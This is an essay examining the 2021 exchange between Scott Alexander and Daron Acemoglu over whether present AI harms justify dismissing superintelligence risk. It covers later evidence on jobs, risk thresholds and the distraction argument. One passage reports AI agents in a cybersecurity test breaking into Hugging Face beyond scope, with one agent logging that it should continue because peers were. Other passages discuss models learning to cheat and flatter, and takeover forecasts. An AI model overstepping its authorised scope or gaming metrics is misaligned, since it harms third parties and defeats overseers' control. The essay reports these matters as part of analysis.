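# Scott Alexander's Reply to Daron Acemoglu on AI Risk and Present Harms

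## What Acemoglu wrote and how Alexander answered

In July 2021 the Washington Post ran *The AI we should fear is already here*, an opinion article by the economist Daron Acemoglu. Acemoglu argued that artificial intelligence was already depriving people of jobs, privacy and fair treatment, and that the public should attend to those harms and stop worrying about superintelligent machines. The blogger Scott Alexander replied within about a week in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* on Astral Codex Ten. He complained that Acemoglu had dismissed the danger of future AI without offering any argument against it, and he thought the same dispute broke out every few months in every major newspaper. A day later Alexander published *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?*, about whether concern for one problem reduces concern for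 another.

Acemoglu is an Institute Professor at MIT who studies how institutions make countries rich or poor. He shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with Simon Johnson and James Robinson for this work. Alexander is a psychiatrist who runs the blog Astral Codex Ten under a pen name and has written about the risks of AI for many years.

Narrow AI is AI built for particular tasks, such as scoring bail risk or recognising faces. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every domain. Present harms are the job loss, biased decisions, surveillance and misinformation that critics attribute to AI already in use. Long-term AI risk is the danger that much more capable AI escapes human control or causes a catastrophe. It is called long-term by convention, though many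 who worry about it expect it within years. At its worst it is an existential risk, which could cause human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The distraction argument is the claim that attention to long-term AI risk takes attention or resources away from present harms.

Neither author keeps strictly to these distinctions. Acemoglu describes AGI as the moment when machines perform at "human or superhuman levels" in most activities, then treats AGI and superintelligence as the same thing. Alexander distrusted the boundary between narrow and general AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, posted in early August 2021, he granted that the distinction might be useful terminology but warned that anyone who took it for a real division in nature would end up confused. He separated a learning program from the thing it learns. A formula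 for parole decisions might add up the gravity of the crime, the offender's age and the offender's race. Asking such a formula to play chess makes no sense, and it will never become superintelligent. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learns by playing against itself, mastered Go, then chess, then shogi. It could not have learned to invent rockets, because rocket design is not a board game. Alexander saw no good answer to whether AlphaZero is narrow or general, and he expected later learning programs to cover more and more ground. His worries about the future of AI concern these learning programs, while Acemoglu's example of narrow AI in the courts is much closer to the parole formula.

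### The op-ed

The Post published the article on 21 or 22 July 2021; a news feed had copied it by 1:13 a.m. on the 22nd. Acemoglu begins by writing that alarm over AI tends to focus too much on some distant point when the world achieves AGI. He names the entrepreneurs Bill Gates and Elon Musk, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the AI researcher Stuart Russell as people who have warned of a superintelligence running amok, but does not describe their arguments. He writes that people should be afraid, "not of what AI might become, but of what it is now." He says that almost all progress to date has come on narrow tasks and has little to do with AGI, and that current systems do nothing close to true reasoning but can still have pernicious effects.

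He then briefly lists the harms. Firms that increase their AI adoption by 1 per cent reduce their hiring by about 1 per cent, according to his research with David Autor, Jonathon Hazell and Pascual Restrepo. Corporations and governments use AI for monitoring, as the Chinese state does with the Uyghurs. American courts use it for bail decisions and increasingly for sentencing. AI is also warping public discourse on social media.

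Acemoglu gives jobs by far the most space. He writes that from the end of the Second World War to the mid-1970s, the United States had strong employment growth and rapid wage growth for workers with and without much education. That ended long before AI. From the 1980s, median wages stagnated and the real earnings of men without a college degree fell sharply. He blames automation and companies moving work abroad, and he claims AI is now accelerating the trend.

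Acemoglu responds to some economists' view that automation makes firms more productive, and that the gains create demand for labour elsewhere in the economy or even in the same firm. He replies that this would have some force if AI were spectacular at what it did, but it is not even very good at things people find easy, such as recognising faces or understanding language. In his view, AI is good enough to replace workers but too weak to produce the gains that would create new jobs for them. The op-ed therefore relies on AI's weakness both to make superintelligence look remote and to support the case that AI is bad for workers today. A much more capable AI would weaken both arguments.

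Acemoglu covers the remaining harms more briefly. AI lets employers watch workers more closely in warehouses, fast-food restaurants and delivery. Algorithms used in criminal justice carry over existing biases and sometimes make them worse. In politics, he sees a problem beyond misinformation, which is that companies and governments can monitor and manipulate millions of people. He considers that power incompatible with true democracy.

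Acemoglu bases his remedy on the view that AI has no fixed course. Societies can let it displace and monitor people, or steer it towards making workers more capable and giving them new things to do. He wants government and society to oversee that choice, since AI's loudest enthusiasts, left alone, will probably choose what benefits themselves and leave others to bear the harm. In his last sentence, he says the best way to reverse this is to recognise the tangible harm AI is doing now "and stop worrying about evil super-intelligence." Between the opening paragraphs and that sentence, he mentions general intelligence only once, to say that current technology is far from it.

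### Alexander's reply

Alexander posted his answer between 26 and 29 July 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Sitemap* lists it directly after a post titled "Mantic Monday 7/26", and the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2021), an audio version of the blog, released its episode on 29 July.

The post has two numbered parts and a conclusion. The first part addresses what Alexander calls the main flaw, and its heading sums up Acemoglu's argument as "AI Is Dangerous Now, So It Can't Be Dangerous Later". Alexander mocks this reasoning with parallels, such as citing today's wildfires to show that nobody needs to fear climate change in 2100. He also thinks researchers who focus on present harms and those who focus on future risks don't need to fight. He writes that the two sides had worked to form alliances, notably at the Asilomar conference, where they agreed on a joint agenda. He adds that some research helps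 with both concerns, such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI system and why it gives the outputs it does.

Alexander says that nobody needs to put down one concern to hold up the other, but he then criticises the case for narrow AI risks, under a subheading that admits the hypocrisy. He finds much of the research on these risks unconvincing. He mainly disputes the jobs claim, pointing out that the paper behind Acemoglu's hiring figure found no discernible effect on employment or wages across whole occupations or industries. He still expects that AI will probably cause unemployment fairly soon, and favours discussing policies such as a universal basic income in advance. He objects that Acemoglu sets visible harms against speculative ones when the visible harm Acemoglu stresses most is so hard to see. Acemoglu was more guarded in *Harms of AI* (2021), an academic paper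 from the same year. There he allowed that there was no conclusive evidence that the costs he analysed were "imminent or substantial", and argued for understanding them before they became hard to reverse. People who worry about superintelligence also tend to argue for acting early on an uncertain danger.

Alexander says almost nothing about algorithmic bias or the threat to democracy, and refers readers to his earlier review of Russell's book *Human Compatible*. He writes that all of these doubts, including his low view of present-harms research, are his "personal bad opinions only" and that he does not represent the long-term AI risk movement. The people who do, he says, are very concerned about narrow AI and keep offering alliances to its critics.

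Alexander begins part two by agreeing that AI helps the Chinese state watch the Uyghurs, which he calls real and extremely bad. But electricity helps it too, so he asks how many of the op-ed's complaints are about AI in particular. He finds Acemoglu's call for oversight so reasonable that it is a platitude, yet still under-argued. He points out that the sixteenth-century Catholic Church would gladly have overseen the printing press, and he finds it unclear how government oversight could restrain a surveillance state that the government itself runs. He puts superintelligence in a different category because it would be a new kind of actor and not just a tool in the hands of bad people.

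Alexander concludes by guessing at Acemoglu's motive. He reasons that Acemoglu is too clever to have written a whole article dismissing fear of superintelligence and left out any argument by accident. He guesses that Acemoglu probably did not care about the topic and wanted to say that narrow AI was doing damage, and that "instead of worrying about superintelligence, worry about this" was a "cute framing device" to bring in a few more readers. The layout of the op-ed fits this guess, since superintelligence appears at the beginning and end and hardly anywhere between. MIT News's short notice of the article also weakly supports it, because the notice describes a case for oversight of AI in the labour market, the courts and politics and does not mention superintelligence.

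Alexander's tone is exasperated from the title onwards. He groups the op-ed with articles in which a luminary from an unrelated field discovers AI risk and calls it stupid, and he says he respects Acemoglu so much that he wishes Acemoglu would stop embarrassing himself. The respect seems genuine, since he praises Acemoglu's economics several times and ends by asking for more of it. Alexander also commits the fault he is attacking. He closes by saying that no regulation will help unless people resist the urge to spread misinformation for clicks. When a reader objects that better incentives might help too, Alexander begins to protest that the line was only a rhetorical device, notices that he wrote it to condemn rhetorical devices, and concedes the point.

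### The step missing from the op-ed

In his heading, Alexander attributes to Acemoglu the conclusion that future AI cannot be dangerous, but the op-ed does not contain it. Acemoglu writes that alarm focuses too much on the future and that people should stop worrying about superintelligence, which is advice about where to direct concern.

Acemoglu never actually argues that worry about superintelligence distracts from present harms, though many readers would take that to be the point of the op-ed. His closing sentence makes ending that worry part of the best way to get AI under better control. This would work only if the worry were holding back action on problems like bail algorithms or warehouse monitoring, and he never explains how it does. The phrase "too much" suggests a limited budget of some kind, but he does not mention legislators' time, newspaper space or research money. Nor does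 he give an example of a measure against present harms that failed because people were thinking about AGI.

Some commenters at Astral Codex Ten ranked the dangers, which does not show that one worry gets in the way of the other. One thought that facial recognition that misidentifies people of colour deserved more concern than a potential future threat. Another, Deiseach, promised to worry about fifty-foot dogs once a normal dog had let go. Other commenters did argue that the worries compete, and Alexander set out their argument the next day. In his version, public interest in AI is limited, so whatever goes to superintelligence is no longer available for unemployment or autonomous weapons, and someone who thinks the near-term risks are bigger may fairly ask for a shift. He allowed that this "potentially makes sense" but argued at length that worries rarely compete in this way. In that second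 post he was therefore replying to his own commenters more than to anything Acemoglu had published.

### What Acemoglu said afterwards

Acemoglu seems never to have answered Alexander in public, but he did return to the subject. In an interview with the Richmond Fed's magazine *Econ Focus*, quoted by the blogger himaginary (2023), he said that arguments about alignment and long-term threats "really confuse the debate" and that he was not worried about AGI taking over humanity. He partly blamed Hollywood and science fiction.

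A year later, in *The AI safety debate is all wrong*, Acemoglu (2024) supplied a mechanism of his own. He argued that the more people talk about how a superintelligent AI might act, the more the public will believe that AGI is imminent, and that investors will then pour money in and technology executives will get "another free pass". The mechanism that commenters had proposed on his behalf depends on public attention running short. His could work however much attention people had to spare, because it requires only that talk of superintelligence acts as advertising for the companies that build AI. The article also counts against Alexander's guess that Acemoglu took up superintelligence in 2021 merely as a hook for readers, since he would then have had little reason to give it an article of its own three years later.

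Acemoglu's view of the technology has changed more than his view of its dangers. In an August 2026 interview with Fortune, *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he said that people would need their heads in the sand to think AI was still a "stochastic parrot", the critics' phrase for a program that strings together plausible words without understanding. He praised its progress in coding and mathematical proof, whereas in the op-ed he had written that AI did nothing close to true reasoning. The dangers he described were still mass joblessness and the damage it would do to democracy.

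## Whether present harms are a reason to dismiss future ones

In his Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander summarizes the op-ed as arguing that some people say AI might be dangerous in the future, but AI is dangerous now, so it can't possibly be dangerous in the future. This argument is invalid because its premises could be true and its conclusion false, since AI could do some damage in 2021 and far more in 2041.

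Alexander offers two parallels. One is the comparison between today's wildfires and climate change in 2100. In the other, people warn of an economic collapse, and the reply is that the Dow fell 0.5 per cent yesterday. The climate parallel is the stronger objection to the op-ed. Today's fires are evidence for the later danger because the same warming is behind both, whereas a small fall in the Dow is ordinary noise and almost no evidence of a coming crash. AI's present harms include some of each kind. A biased bail formula is little help in understanding superintelligence, but an AI system that cheats on its tests might be a real warning.

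### A better version of the argument

Acemoglu concluded only that people should stop worrying about superintelligence, which is easier to defend than the claim that it can't be dangerous. His conclusion needs three premises: superintelligence is remote, the present harms are certain, and effort should go to certain harms before remote ones. This is reasonable, just as a town would fix a burst water main before commissioning a study of sea levels, but it only shows that present harms should come first. To show that people should stop worrying, Acemoglu would have to establish that the remote danger deserves no effort at all or, as the distraction argument claims, that worrying about it gets in the way of work on present harms.

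Alexander wrote that the op-ed did not contain "a single argument" besides the claim that AI does bad things now. That is a little unfair, because Acemoglu also asserted that AI was nowhere near true reasoning and that recent progress had little to do with AGI. Alexander quotes both assertions himself, and if true, they would be some reason to think superintelligence was far off.

But Acemoglu offered no evidence for these two sentences and did not say how far off he meant. Nor did he explain why Stuart Russell, who knew the limits of 2021's systems as well as anyone, was worried anyway. He used the sentences mainly to introduce the point that weak AI can still hurt people. A commenter at Astral Codex Ten came closer to making the argument, finding it hard to believe that human-like thought was near when powerful PCs struggled to render PDFs. The op-ed does contain a relevant premise, which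 Alexander should have answered even though Acemoglu barely supported it.

### How unlikely a disaster must be before people can ignore it

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that even if superintelligence is remote and a catastrophe is unlikely, that is not enough to dismiss the danger. The more disastrous a possible failure would be, he argues, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was responding mainly to a 2023 *Nature* editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a headline that would also fit Acemoglu's op-ed.

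The principle is easiest to see in terms of expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. In an invented example, a present harm is certain to kill 100,000 people, while an AI catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people alive has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The expected loss is 100,000 lives from the present harm and eight million from the catastrophe, which is eighty times as many. The two losses would be equal if the probability of the catastrophe were 1 in 80,000 (100,000 divided by eight billion). Anyone who dismisses the catastrophe as the smaller problem has to be confident that its probability is lower than that.

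People are often wrong about how small a risk is. Price's main example is the Space Shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven, after managers overruled engineers who had warned against launching in the cold. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. When the physicist Richard Feynman asked NASA's engineers, they put it at about 1 in 100 launches. A sceptic about AI should allow for the same kind of error. Someone who is 99 per cent sure that a catastrophe is impossible, but admits that its probability might be 1 in 10 if they are wrong, should put the overall probability at 1 in 1,000, the figure in the example above.

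Price suggests commercial aviation as a rough standard. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is around one in ten million per flight. He treats this as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that threatened the human species. The comparison is loose because aviation risk can be measured per flight, and AI has no obvious equivalent unit.

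Price's point about the burden of proof doesn't depend on it. Hospitals admit many people with harmless chest pain so as not to miss a heart attack, and criminal courts let some guilty people go so as not to convict the innocent. In both cases the burden of proof falls on whoever risks making the worse mistake. Price thinks that wrongly dismissing an existential risk is so much worse than wrongly worrying about one that the people who dismiss it carry the heavier burden, even when they are experts.

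An obvious objection is Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to repay you a huge sum tomorrow. However little you believe him, he can always name a sum large enough to make the expected gain favour handing it over. If tiny probabilities count, it seems that anyone can block any technology by describing a sufficiently awful disaster. Price accepts that this worry is reasonable and says that in practice people have to rely on the expertise of whoever raises the alarm. But he thinks the worry does not apply to AI at present, because the claimed probabilities of disaster are "very far from tiny".

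I find this answer good enough for this case, though it doesn't solve the general puzzle. It also makes the probability matter again. At one in a billion, the expected loss in the example falls to eight lives, and the present harm easily comes first. Acemoglu's premise that the risk is remote could therefore support his conclusion, but only if he could establish it with extraordinary confidence, which he can't do with a sentence about what AI could not do in 2021.

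Price's principle is also about which risks to ignore, not how to divide a budget. Suppose another million dollars would save a hundred lives from a present harm, and nobody knew a useful way to spend it on superintelligence. The money should then go to the present harm, however large the expected loss from superintelligence. Acemoglu could have made a better argument by claiming that early work on superintelligence was useless in this way.

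### Whether superintelligence is remote

The claim that AI does nothing close to true reasoning is now hard to defend. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The result implies two other central conjectures of analysis. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also produced with AI, followed in November. Someone could still define "true reasoning" to exclude these proofs, but that definition would be little help in judging what AI can do.

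Acemoglu has changed his mind about this too, and he now mocks the "stochastic parrot" view. In the July 2026 Conversations with Tyler episode *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite*, he said that models had advanced faster than he expected when he wrote his 2024 paper on AI and productivity. But he said the applications that ordinary firms need had developed slowly, so he would raise his estimates only a little.

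Acemoglu still doubts that AGI is close. In June 2026 he told Fortune that current models can't read a room or make non-obvious connections across fields (Lichtenberg, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, 2026). He expected firms to automate only about 5 per cent of tasks profitably in the near term, which would add 1 or 1.5 per cent to GDP. He said the enormous gains that AI companies forecast would require something close to AGI.

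This is a better argument that the danger is remote than the one in the op-ed, because Acemoglu now takes into account what AI does well. But much of it is about how quickly AI will spread through the economy. Slow adoption would be good for workers, and it is only weak evidence about the danger of losing control of AI. An AI system doesn't need to be able to replace a teacher or be popular with small businesses to break into a company's servers.

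Acemoglu has also signed warnings that are hard to reconcile with "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence". In October 2025 he signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and Business Today's *‘Father of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton joins global plea to ban Superintelligent AI* (2025) named him among the prominent signers. According to the text given in Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), the ban would last until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable.

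In July 2026 he also signed *We Must Act Now*, a statement by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates. It begins by saying that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years", according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*.

Acemoglu's signatures don't show that he expects superintelligence soon. The word "may" commits signatories to little, and he had his own reasons for joining the economists. In *We Must Act Now* (2026), the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's announcement of the statement, he spoke of redirecting AI to benefit workers and society. Axios reported a post on X in which he called the current focus on AGI "an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work". He could oppose that agenda without thinking it will succeed. Still, the 2025 text he signed treats superintelligence as something that might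 be unsafe and uncontrollable.

By October 2026 he had gone further. In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, Acemoglu (2026) distinguished the question of whose interests AI serves from "the more urgent challenge of preventing superintelligent rogue AI", and wrote that both certainly matter. That nearly reverses the op-ed's priorities. He added that he saw no compelling evidence that models would escape human control if companies trained and monitored them better. He concedes a good deal with that condition, since better training and monitoring is much of what safety researchers have been asking for.

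Acemoglu was writing about an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One agent wrote in its log that the attack was outside the intended scope, but that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it, so they should continue. Acemoglu blames the way companies train these models. Reinforcement learning strongly rewards a model for scoring well on imperfect measures such as user approval or completed tasks, so the model learns to cheat and flatter. He calls the result "distorted intelligence" and contrasts it with superintelligence.

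The economist Joshua Gans (2026) replied in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* that the two go together. He pointed out that AI safety researchers have traditionally worried about a very capable system pursuing a badly specified goal. I think Gans is right. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, starts from almost the same diagnosis as Acemoglu. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026).

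It is hard to keep calling a danger distant when someone with Christiano's record puts it within three years. He may well be wrong about the date, and one expert's forecast does not establish a probability, but anyone using Price's principle would need a strong reason to give his view almost no weight. The break-in at Hugging Face is comparable to the wildfires in Alexander's parallel, because it was a present harm that came from a fault in training, and that fault could do much more damage in a more capable system.

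### Whether the damage to jobs is visible

The remaining premise is that the present harms are certain. Some are, including the surveillance of the Uyghurs, which Alexander acknowledged. But Acemoglu wrote mostly about harm to jobs, for which there was little evidence in 2021.

The main figure in Acemoglu's op-ed, 1 per cent, came from a study of American online job advertisements that he wrote with David Autor, Jonathon Hazell and Pascual Restrepo. They found that as workplaces whose tasks existing AI could perform hired more people with AI skills, they hired fewer people for other jobs. Alexander pointed out that the effect did not show up across whole occupations or industries.

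Both findings can be true. Imagine two firms that each hire 100 people a year. One adopts AI and hires 90. The other does not adopt it and hires 110, including the ten people the first firm turned away. Hiring at the adopter has fallen by 10 per cent, while the industry still hires 200 people. Comparing the two firms would exaggerate the effect, because it would show a gap of 20 when the adopter had cut only ten.

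AI could be reducing hiring without a visible effect on the economy-wide figures. If 1,000 firms would each hire 100 people, but 20 of them adopt AI and hire ten fewer people each, the economy loses 200 hires out of 100,000. That is 0.2 per cent, too small to distinguish from normal yearly variation. The losses are still real, and they would grow as more firms adopted AI.

We can't tell from the study which of these pictures is closer to the truth. The economists concluded that AI was replacing people in some tasks but was "not yet having detectable aggregate labor market consequences". Acemoglu left this out of the op-ed, and a reader of the Post could easily have thought that the study had measured job losses across the economy.

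Alexander also cited Keller Scholl and Robin Hanson, who he said had tried the same analysis and got the same result. That overstates the similarity. In *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (2020), they studied expert ratings of how automated American jobs were between 1999 and 2019, and found no systematic changes in pay or employment in jobs that became more automated. This is useful evidence about automation in general, but most of it concerns older technology. Even so, Alexander had the stronger argument on this point. Acemoglu's own paper *Harms of AI*, dated August 2021, a month after the op-ed, is more guarded.

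The evidence has become more worrying since then, mostly for particular groups of workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. The first version found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. As with the two firms above, a relative fall does not show what happened to total employment. Rising interest rates and cutbacks at technology companies after a hiring spree may also explain part of the fall, though the researchers tried to allow for shocks to individual firms.

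Chatbots can also do much of the work in call centres. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that call centre employment was 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of chatbots. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who left found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. But the Philippine industry association says its contact centres and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, as The Straits Times reported in *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026).

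Other researchers have found almost no effect on workers. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers to official records for *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). They found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in any of eleven exposed occupations, and could rule out average effects larger than 1 per cent. But their data end in 2024, before companies had agents that could finish a day's work unaided.

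I think AI is probably making it harder for some young people to start their careers and shrinking some kinds of office work, while any effect on total employment is still too small to see clearly. Acemoglu's view in 2026 is similar. He told Lichtenberg that customer service employment had barely changed in recent years. In a July essay, which appears in Chinese in Huxiu's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), he estimated that AI would be able to take over less than 5 per cent of work completely in the next ten years.

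The harm Acemoglu called the most ominous in 2021 is still mostly a fear about the future. He told Lichtenberg that liberal democracy could not survive if 50, 60 or 70 per cent of people became jobless and lost hope and dignity. He thinks nothing of the kind is likely within ten years, but he still wants society to change course now. His reason is apparently that the outcome would be so terrible, which is very close to Price's reasoning.

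## Whether worry about one risk reduces worry about the other

Someone could take both dangers seriously and still want less talk of superintelligence if that talk drew concern away from present harms. Alexander's commenters made this argument in Acemoglu's defense.

In his second Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander tried the same argument on other subjects. Nobody says that people should stop worrying about police brutality and worry about police faking evidence, because the two abuses are so alike that anger about one helps campaigners against the other. Nobody tells people to worry about new COVID variants in poor countries instead of Republican obstruction in Congress either, because those problems are so unrelated. That leaves only topics similar enough to compete for the same concern but not similar enough for concern about one to help the other. Alexander guessed that Acemoglu might place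 AI among them, and tested the idea with some near copies of the AI case. One of these, that people should forget pandemic preparedness and worry about everyone dying of pneumonia right now, sounded just as false to him.

Borrowing from economics, he then called two concerns complements if more of one raises the other, and substitutes if more of one lowers the other. Many pairs are neutral. Vineyards and space programmes both use land, labour and capital, but nobody thinks of them as competitors. Alexander expected closely related topics to be either complements or substitutes, but thought it hard to tell which. He joked that the critics must have found the only two substitutes in the intellectual universe.

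The joke depends on people rarely making such arguments, but that rarity is weak evidence about whether trade-offs exist. Alexander suggests that causes may have a gentleman's agreement not to attack each other, which fails only when one side considers the other worthless. If such an agreement exists, people could leave real trade-offs unmentioned. Some people also make the kind of argument he thought nobody made. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in the magazine Noema, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues write that making asteroid strikes a major global priority would divert resources from problems like climate change.

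Environmentalism is a popular parallel too, since few people accuse climate campaigners of distracting from overfishing or habitat loss. Grunewald, who works in AI governance and looked for evidence of distraction in 2023, was not convinced by the parallel. Hardly any environmentalists care only about the nearer problems, and the few who do complain that climate change gets all the attention. Many people who care about AI's present harms do not believe in the long-term danger, so there are more people to complain about distraction.

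### Why critics expect a trade-off

The complaint became common in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. That May, many leading AI researchers and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, objected in October that calling hypothetical harms more important "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

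*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises other reasons given in the *Nature* editorial of that June. According to the editorial, talk of doomsday encourages countries to race for AI, which brings companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. Such talk also lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023), a reply to the editorial, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

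Richards and colleagues came closest to explaining how one worry displaces another. Governments pass only so many laws a year, and academics can study only so many risks. People also take cues from each other about what deserves attention, so public discussion tends to converge on a few subjects. Regulators who have superintelligence in mind may write rules that suit other problems badly. For example, limits on releasing AI models openly might help stop a rogue system but could hinder rules meant to make AI transparent or prevent monopolies.

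Even when people have limited attention, they can give more of it to one AI risk without giving less to the other. Suppose a reader spends 120 minutes a week on the news: 15 on AI's present harms, 5 on superintelligence and 100 on football. After some alarming headlines, the reader spends 15 minutes on superintelligence but still 120 in total. If the reader allows AI only 20 minutes in all, present harms drop to 5. But if the extra ten minutes come from football, present harms keep their 15. The headlines might even make the reader more curious about AI in general, so that present harms rise to 20 and football falls to 85.

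Richards and colleagues also claim that giving priority to existential risk may impair work on known harms, but that the reverse is not true. This asymmetry does not follow from finite attention either, since an hour spent on bail algorithms cannot also be spent on superintelligence. It follows only if work on present harms is also the best protection against extinction, which they believe. They expect society to pass many checkpoints on the way to a dangerous AI, and to be able to deal with the problem at each one. Their objection is also narrower than Acemoglu's, because they want some research on existential risk to continue and oppose only making it a global priority.

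Swoboda and colleagues turned the popular complaint into a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- Technology executives dominate public discussion of policy while calling for self-regulation.
- AI companies frame that discussion around future risks.
- Political leaders aim their legislative proposals at future AI.

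The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms of AI today. The conclusion follows from the two premises, so a critic has to show that one of them is false.

For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI did rise nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm. Executives had power over policy long before this debate, and those in tobacco and energy usually played down risks. Companies also talk about present problems. When Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate images in 2024, its chief executive called them unacceptable and took the feature offline.

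This is a good answer to anyone who treats the four effects as established, but it is less convincing as evidence that they are absent. Even if ChatGPT started the investment boom, talk of superintelligence could have added to it, as Acemoglu argued in 2024 when he complained that such talk makes AGI seem imminent. Swoboda and colleagues also accept that there may be some trade-offs. For instance, removing bias and toxic language from a training dataset might do nothing about existential risk. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on that risk.

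### Testing the effect of headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) test this most directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The two political scientists registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments with 10,800 different people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

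The researchers divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and the control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

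Study 3 had the largest sample and used all three measures. Its headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, with an adjusted p-value of 0.01. The rise on a ten-point scale was 0.31 points, which was not significant after correction. If people had a fixed amount of worry about AI, their concern about immediate harms should have fallen. The table gives the effect of these headlines on ratings of immediate harms.

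| Study | Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capability | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| 2 | Impact | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| 3 | Capability | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Capability | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| 3 | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| 3 | Impact | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

All four estimates in Study 3 are small and positive, and none is significant after correction for multiple testing. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, so at the usual 5 per cent threshold, three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

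A statistically insignificant result does not rule out a real fall. A rough calculation from the unadjusted p-values in Study 3 gives 95 per cent intervals with lower ends of about −0.1 for capability and −0.2 for likelihood and impact, on ten-point scales. A small amount of distraction is therefore possible, but a drop of half a point is hard to reconcile with these results.

In Study 2, however, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, and the adjusted p-value of 0.051 narrowly missed the threshold for significance. Perhaps job loss seemed less serious to someone who had just read about the end of humanity, which is roughly what the critics fear. Study 3 had a larger sample and did not find this drop, but it was not an exact replication. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, and each participant in that study rated one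 statement of each kind, whereas participants in Study 3 rated all of them. The impact scale may also be a poor measure of concern, because people in Study 3 gave existential risks about the same impact as immediate harms and benefits, even though a catastrophe would presumably have a much larger one.

The experiments have two larger limits. Reading five headlines once is very different from following the news for a year. Participants also gave their opinions on scales that let them rate every danger highly, so they never had to give up one concern for another, as a legislator with one free afternoon must. The results count strongly against the idea that hearing about extinction makes ordinary people stop caring about bias or jobs, but they provide little evidence about how anyone spends time or money.

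Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. There were three messages each on jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best and those about children also did well, while those about existential risk came last overall.

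The test compared messages with one another, so some theme had to rank below the others. It does not show whether hearing about extinction weakens a later appeal about jobs. But extinction moves so few people that it is unlikely to be taking up most of the public's concern. The result is more credible because Trippenbach and colleagues want action on existential risk and had no obvious reason to hope that messages about it would do poorly.

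### Searches, grants and news coverage

Before these experiments, the main evidence was Grunewald's study from late 2023. Grunewald used Google searches since January 2022 to test whether interest in existential risk reduced interest in present harms and in the people and organisations working on them. Because news about AI can raise both kinds of interest at once, Grunewald assumed that general interest in AI affects both, and that interest in existential risk may also affect interest in present harms. After allowing for general interest, Grunewald treated the remaining association as an effect of interest in existential risk.

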